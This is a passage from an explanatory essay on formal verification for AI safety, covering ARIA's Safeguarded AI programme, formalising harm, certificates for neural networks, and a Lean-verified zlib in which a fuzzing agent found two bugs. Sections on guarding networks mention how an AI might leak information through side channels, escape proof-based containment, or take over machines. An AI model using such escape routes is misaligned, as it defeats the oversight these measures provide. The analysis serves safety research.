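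ARIA also cancelled a planned funding round for *cyber-physical systems*, in which software controls physical equipment. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android phones. ARIA also acknowledges there that the programme had wrongly assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available. This matters because a gatekeeper can't restrain someone who runs the same model without it.

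ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and the state of politics rather than to failed proofs, so it doesn't refute the original idea. The new plan still lists power grids, transport and medical devices as later targets, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. But ARIA has moved towards problems where people can write a precise specification and where the world model mostly describes computers.

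### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to formalise. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone can depend on that person's health, plans and circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. A proxy that is easier to measure may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Even the robot's simple specification has a gap, because it allows the robot to park across a fire exit.

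Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or cautious ones that rule out more than necessary. AI systems could also help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict, for people to judge. They also reply that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too, which is fair but shows only that the difficulty is widespread.

The more convincing reply is to prove narrower properties. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can prove a DNA sequence harmless, since this would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. A commenter objected that the proposals also include the much simpler task of building a synthesis machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Both are right, because they are discussing different properties. Formal proof can readily cover the comparison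 of a sequence with a list of known pathogens, but the list won't include one that someone designs next year.

Better proof tools don't reduce this problem. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that software should check the answer and people the question. Ammann likewise expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme is about helping people write and audit them.

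### Models of a world that is hard to model

Dickson also objects, more broadly, that proofs apply to symbols, while safety concerns physical events. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but the guarantee covered only faults in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. If that is right, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

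Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation followed one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A proof would also need measurements of the particular body it covers. Google researchers took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

A world model doesn't have to be this detailed, provided it allows for everything that could happen. The robot's model contains no psychology, and people in it may do anything as long as they stay below 3 metres per second. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment of human behaviour, which computer scientists call *nondeterminism*.

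The method works for the robot because a physical limit covers every person. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a sceptic asks how anyone could do the same for human psychology to prove that an AI system won't manipulate people. A model that allows every possible reaction to a message would include readers who respond to harmless advice by hurting someone, so almost no message would pass. To prove anything useful, the model has to exclude some reactions, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

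Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so accurate enough models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan and every outcome. Their stronger argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least lets people examine them.

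### What people have proved about networks

Model size is no longer the main obstacle to proving the kind of property that Lipschitz certificates cover. Murray notes that recent work applies these certificates to models with billions of parameters, though most such methods assume exact arithmetic. The certificates scale because each check only compares a margin with a constant. By comparison, the largest network in Manino and colleagues' bit-for-bit tests had 170,000 parameters.

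These certificates show only that a label is robust, and a robust label may still be wrong or dangerous to act on. Stronger properties are easiest to write when the inputs have a physical meaning. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Their designers wrote nine safety properties, including that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A camera network receives only pixels, and no formula defines which pixels show a pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that researchers therefore usually verify small regions around pictures they already have.

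In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted to prove how well a model performs overall, not just near one input. They trained 151 small transformers to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has a single layer, which gives each input number a weight and then copies mainly the numbers with the most weight. They found that each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the next smaller one, so the largest usually dominates.

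The simplest proof of accuracy runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A shorter proof uses what the researchers had learned about the weights. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and relies on a mathematical argument that these cover the worst cases. It needed about four million times less computation and proved an accuracy of at least 95.3%. A third proof needed 16 times less computation than the second but proved an accuracy of only at least 70.2%.

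For inputs of twenty numbers, running every case would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The three-number method proved an average accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes.

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because the researchers can't explain every part of the model. A proof has to assume the unexplained parts combine in the worst possible way. If a hundred parts can each shift the output by 0.01, the proof must allow for a total shift of 1, although random shifts would typically add up to about 0.1. Worst-case bounds on rounding in language models fail for the same reason. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to larger models, because the errors can grow quickly from one component to the next.

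In the essay *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an advocate of formal methods treats the experiment as roughly a negative result and doesn't expect anyone to verify large transformers this way, because the proofs would require too much computation. That may be too pessimistic about a first attempt on a toy problem, but nobody has yet shown that the method works on a large model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents another use for the method, measuring how well researchers understand a network, since a better explanation leads to a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

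Gross and colleagues left rounding for later. Their argument concerns exact numbers, but both the network and the program that computes the lower bound b on its accuracy use floating point. A complete proof would have to show that the computed bound is within some ε of the exact one, and that the deployed network's accuracy is within some ε′ of the real-number model's. The deployed accuracy would then be at least b − ε − ε′. Rounding can change an answer only when two candidate answers have nearly equal scores, so in ordinary models of this size ε′ is probably far smaller than the 4.6 percentage points lost to unexplained parts.

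### A verified program with two faults

Proofs about ordinary software are much further along. In one recent project, ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. Their main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of this program in April 2026. A Claude agent received the code without the proofs or documentation, so that it wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. In about 19 hours, the agent ran the program almost 106 million times, mostly looking for damaged files that would make the program fail. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, an excellent result for software that reads compressed files, but it found two faults elsewhere.

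One bug was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which the agents had proved nothing about. A 156-byte file can be labelled as containing several exabytes of data. The program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, and crashed.

The other was the memory error in Lean's runtime mentioned earlier. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The program could then write far more data than it had room for. Like rounding errors, this fault came from a difference between mathematical arithmetic and the machine's.

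Someone who reads only the main theorem could expect more than it guarantees. The theorem covers only files that the library's own compressor produced, but an attacker can send any file. Even a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged could satisfy it. The agents also proved that parts of the program follow the standard compression methods, which helps rule out such a compressor.

Extending a proof to more of the system makes its statement longer, and people have to read that statement. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives the example of software that controls a nuclear reactor, where a proof could also include the compiler, the chip and the reactor's changing temperature. People may also not know how the parts they describe actually behave. In the Rowhammer attack, for instance, a program changes data in memory by repeatedly reading nearby locations, which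 an ordinary model of a memory chip rules out.

### Guarding a network instead of verifying it

Engineers can avoid many of the difficulties with large networks by proving properties of the equipment around them. Ammann's plan includes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. In the warehouse, a neural network can choose the robot's route while a short program watches the distance to the nearest person and brakes when necessary. The proof covers the short program and the brakes, so it doesn't get harder when the network gets larger.

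The monitor still needs data on where people are. If another neural network finds them in camera images, the proof assumes that this network never misses anyone. With a laser scanner, which measures the distance to any object, the proof needs weaker assumptions because the scanner doesn't have to recognise people.

The same arrangement works for software. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* proposes letting an AI system affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a given specification. The code might still do harm that the specification doesn't exclude, or leak information through a *side channel* such as the time a calculation takes. According to the essay, an extremely capable AI could probably escape, so proof should be one layer of protection among several.

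Some practical evidence supports this approach. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even in a helicopter with people on board. Proofs like these make it harder for an attacker or an escaped AI system to take over a machine, but they don't make the AI system itself any safer to talk to.

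### How rounding compares with the other doubts

The robot example gives a rough sense of scale. The table ranks the sources of doubt by how much harm each could plausibly do there.

| Source of doubt | Effect on the robot's guarantee | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The specification omits a harm | The robot may block a fire exit | Human review, which never proves completeness |
| The world model is wrong | With worn brakes, 1.75 m should be 3.5 m | Measurement, safety margins, monitoring |
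| The proof leaves out a component | A sensor may miss a person | A wider proof or a simpler component |
| The proof checker has a bug | Any false claim could pass, but this is rare | Several independent checkers |
| Rounding | Less than a thousandth of a millimetre | An exact check or a small margin |

A braking distance of exactly 1.75 metres leaves no slack for rounding, so even a tiny error could make the proof false. Increasing it to 1.76 metres adds about ten thousand times the margin that single-precision rounding requires. But adding margin cannot fix a specification that omits fire exits.

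Rounding matters more in proofs about large language models, because worst-case bounds on the errors can be too large for any proof to succeed. It also matters more when someone stands to gain from a false certificate and can deliberately enlarge the network's rounding errors, as Murray did. A regulator who accepts safety proofs from AI developers should therefore require exact checks and rounding bounds, even though honest developers would rarely fail them.
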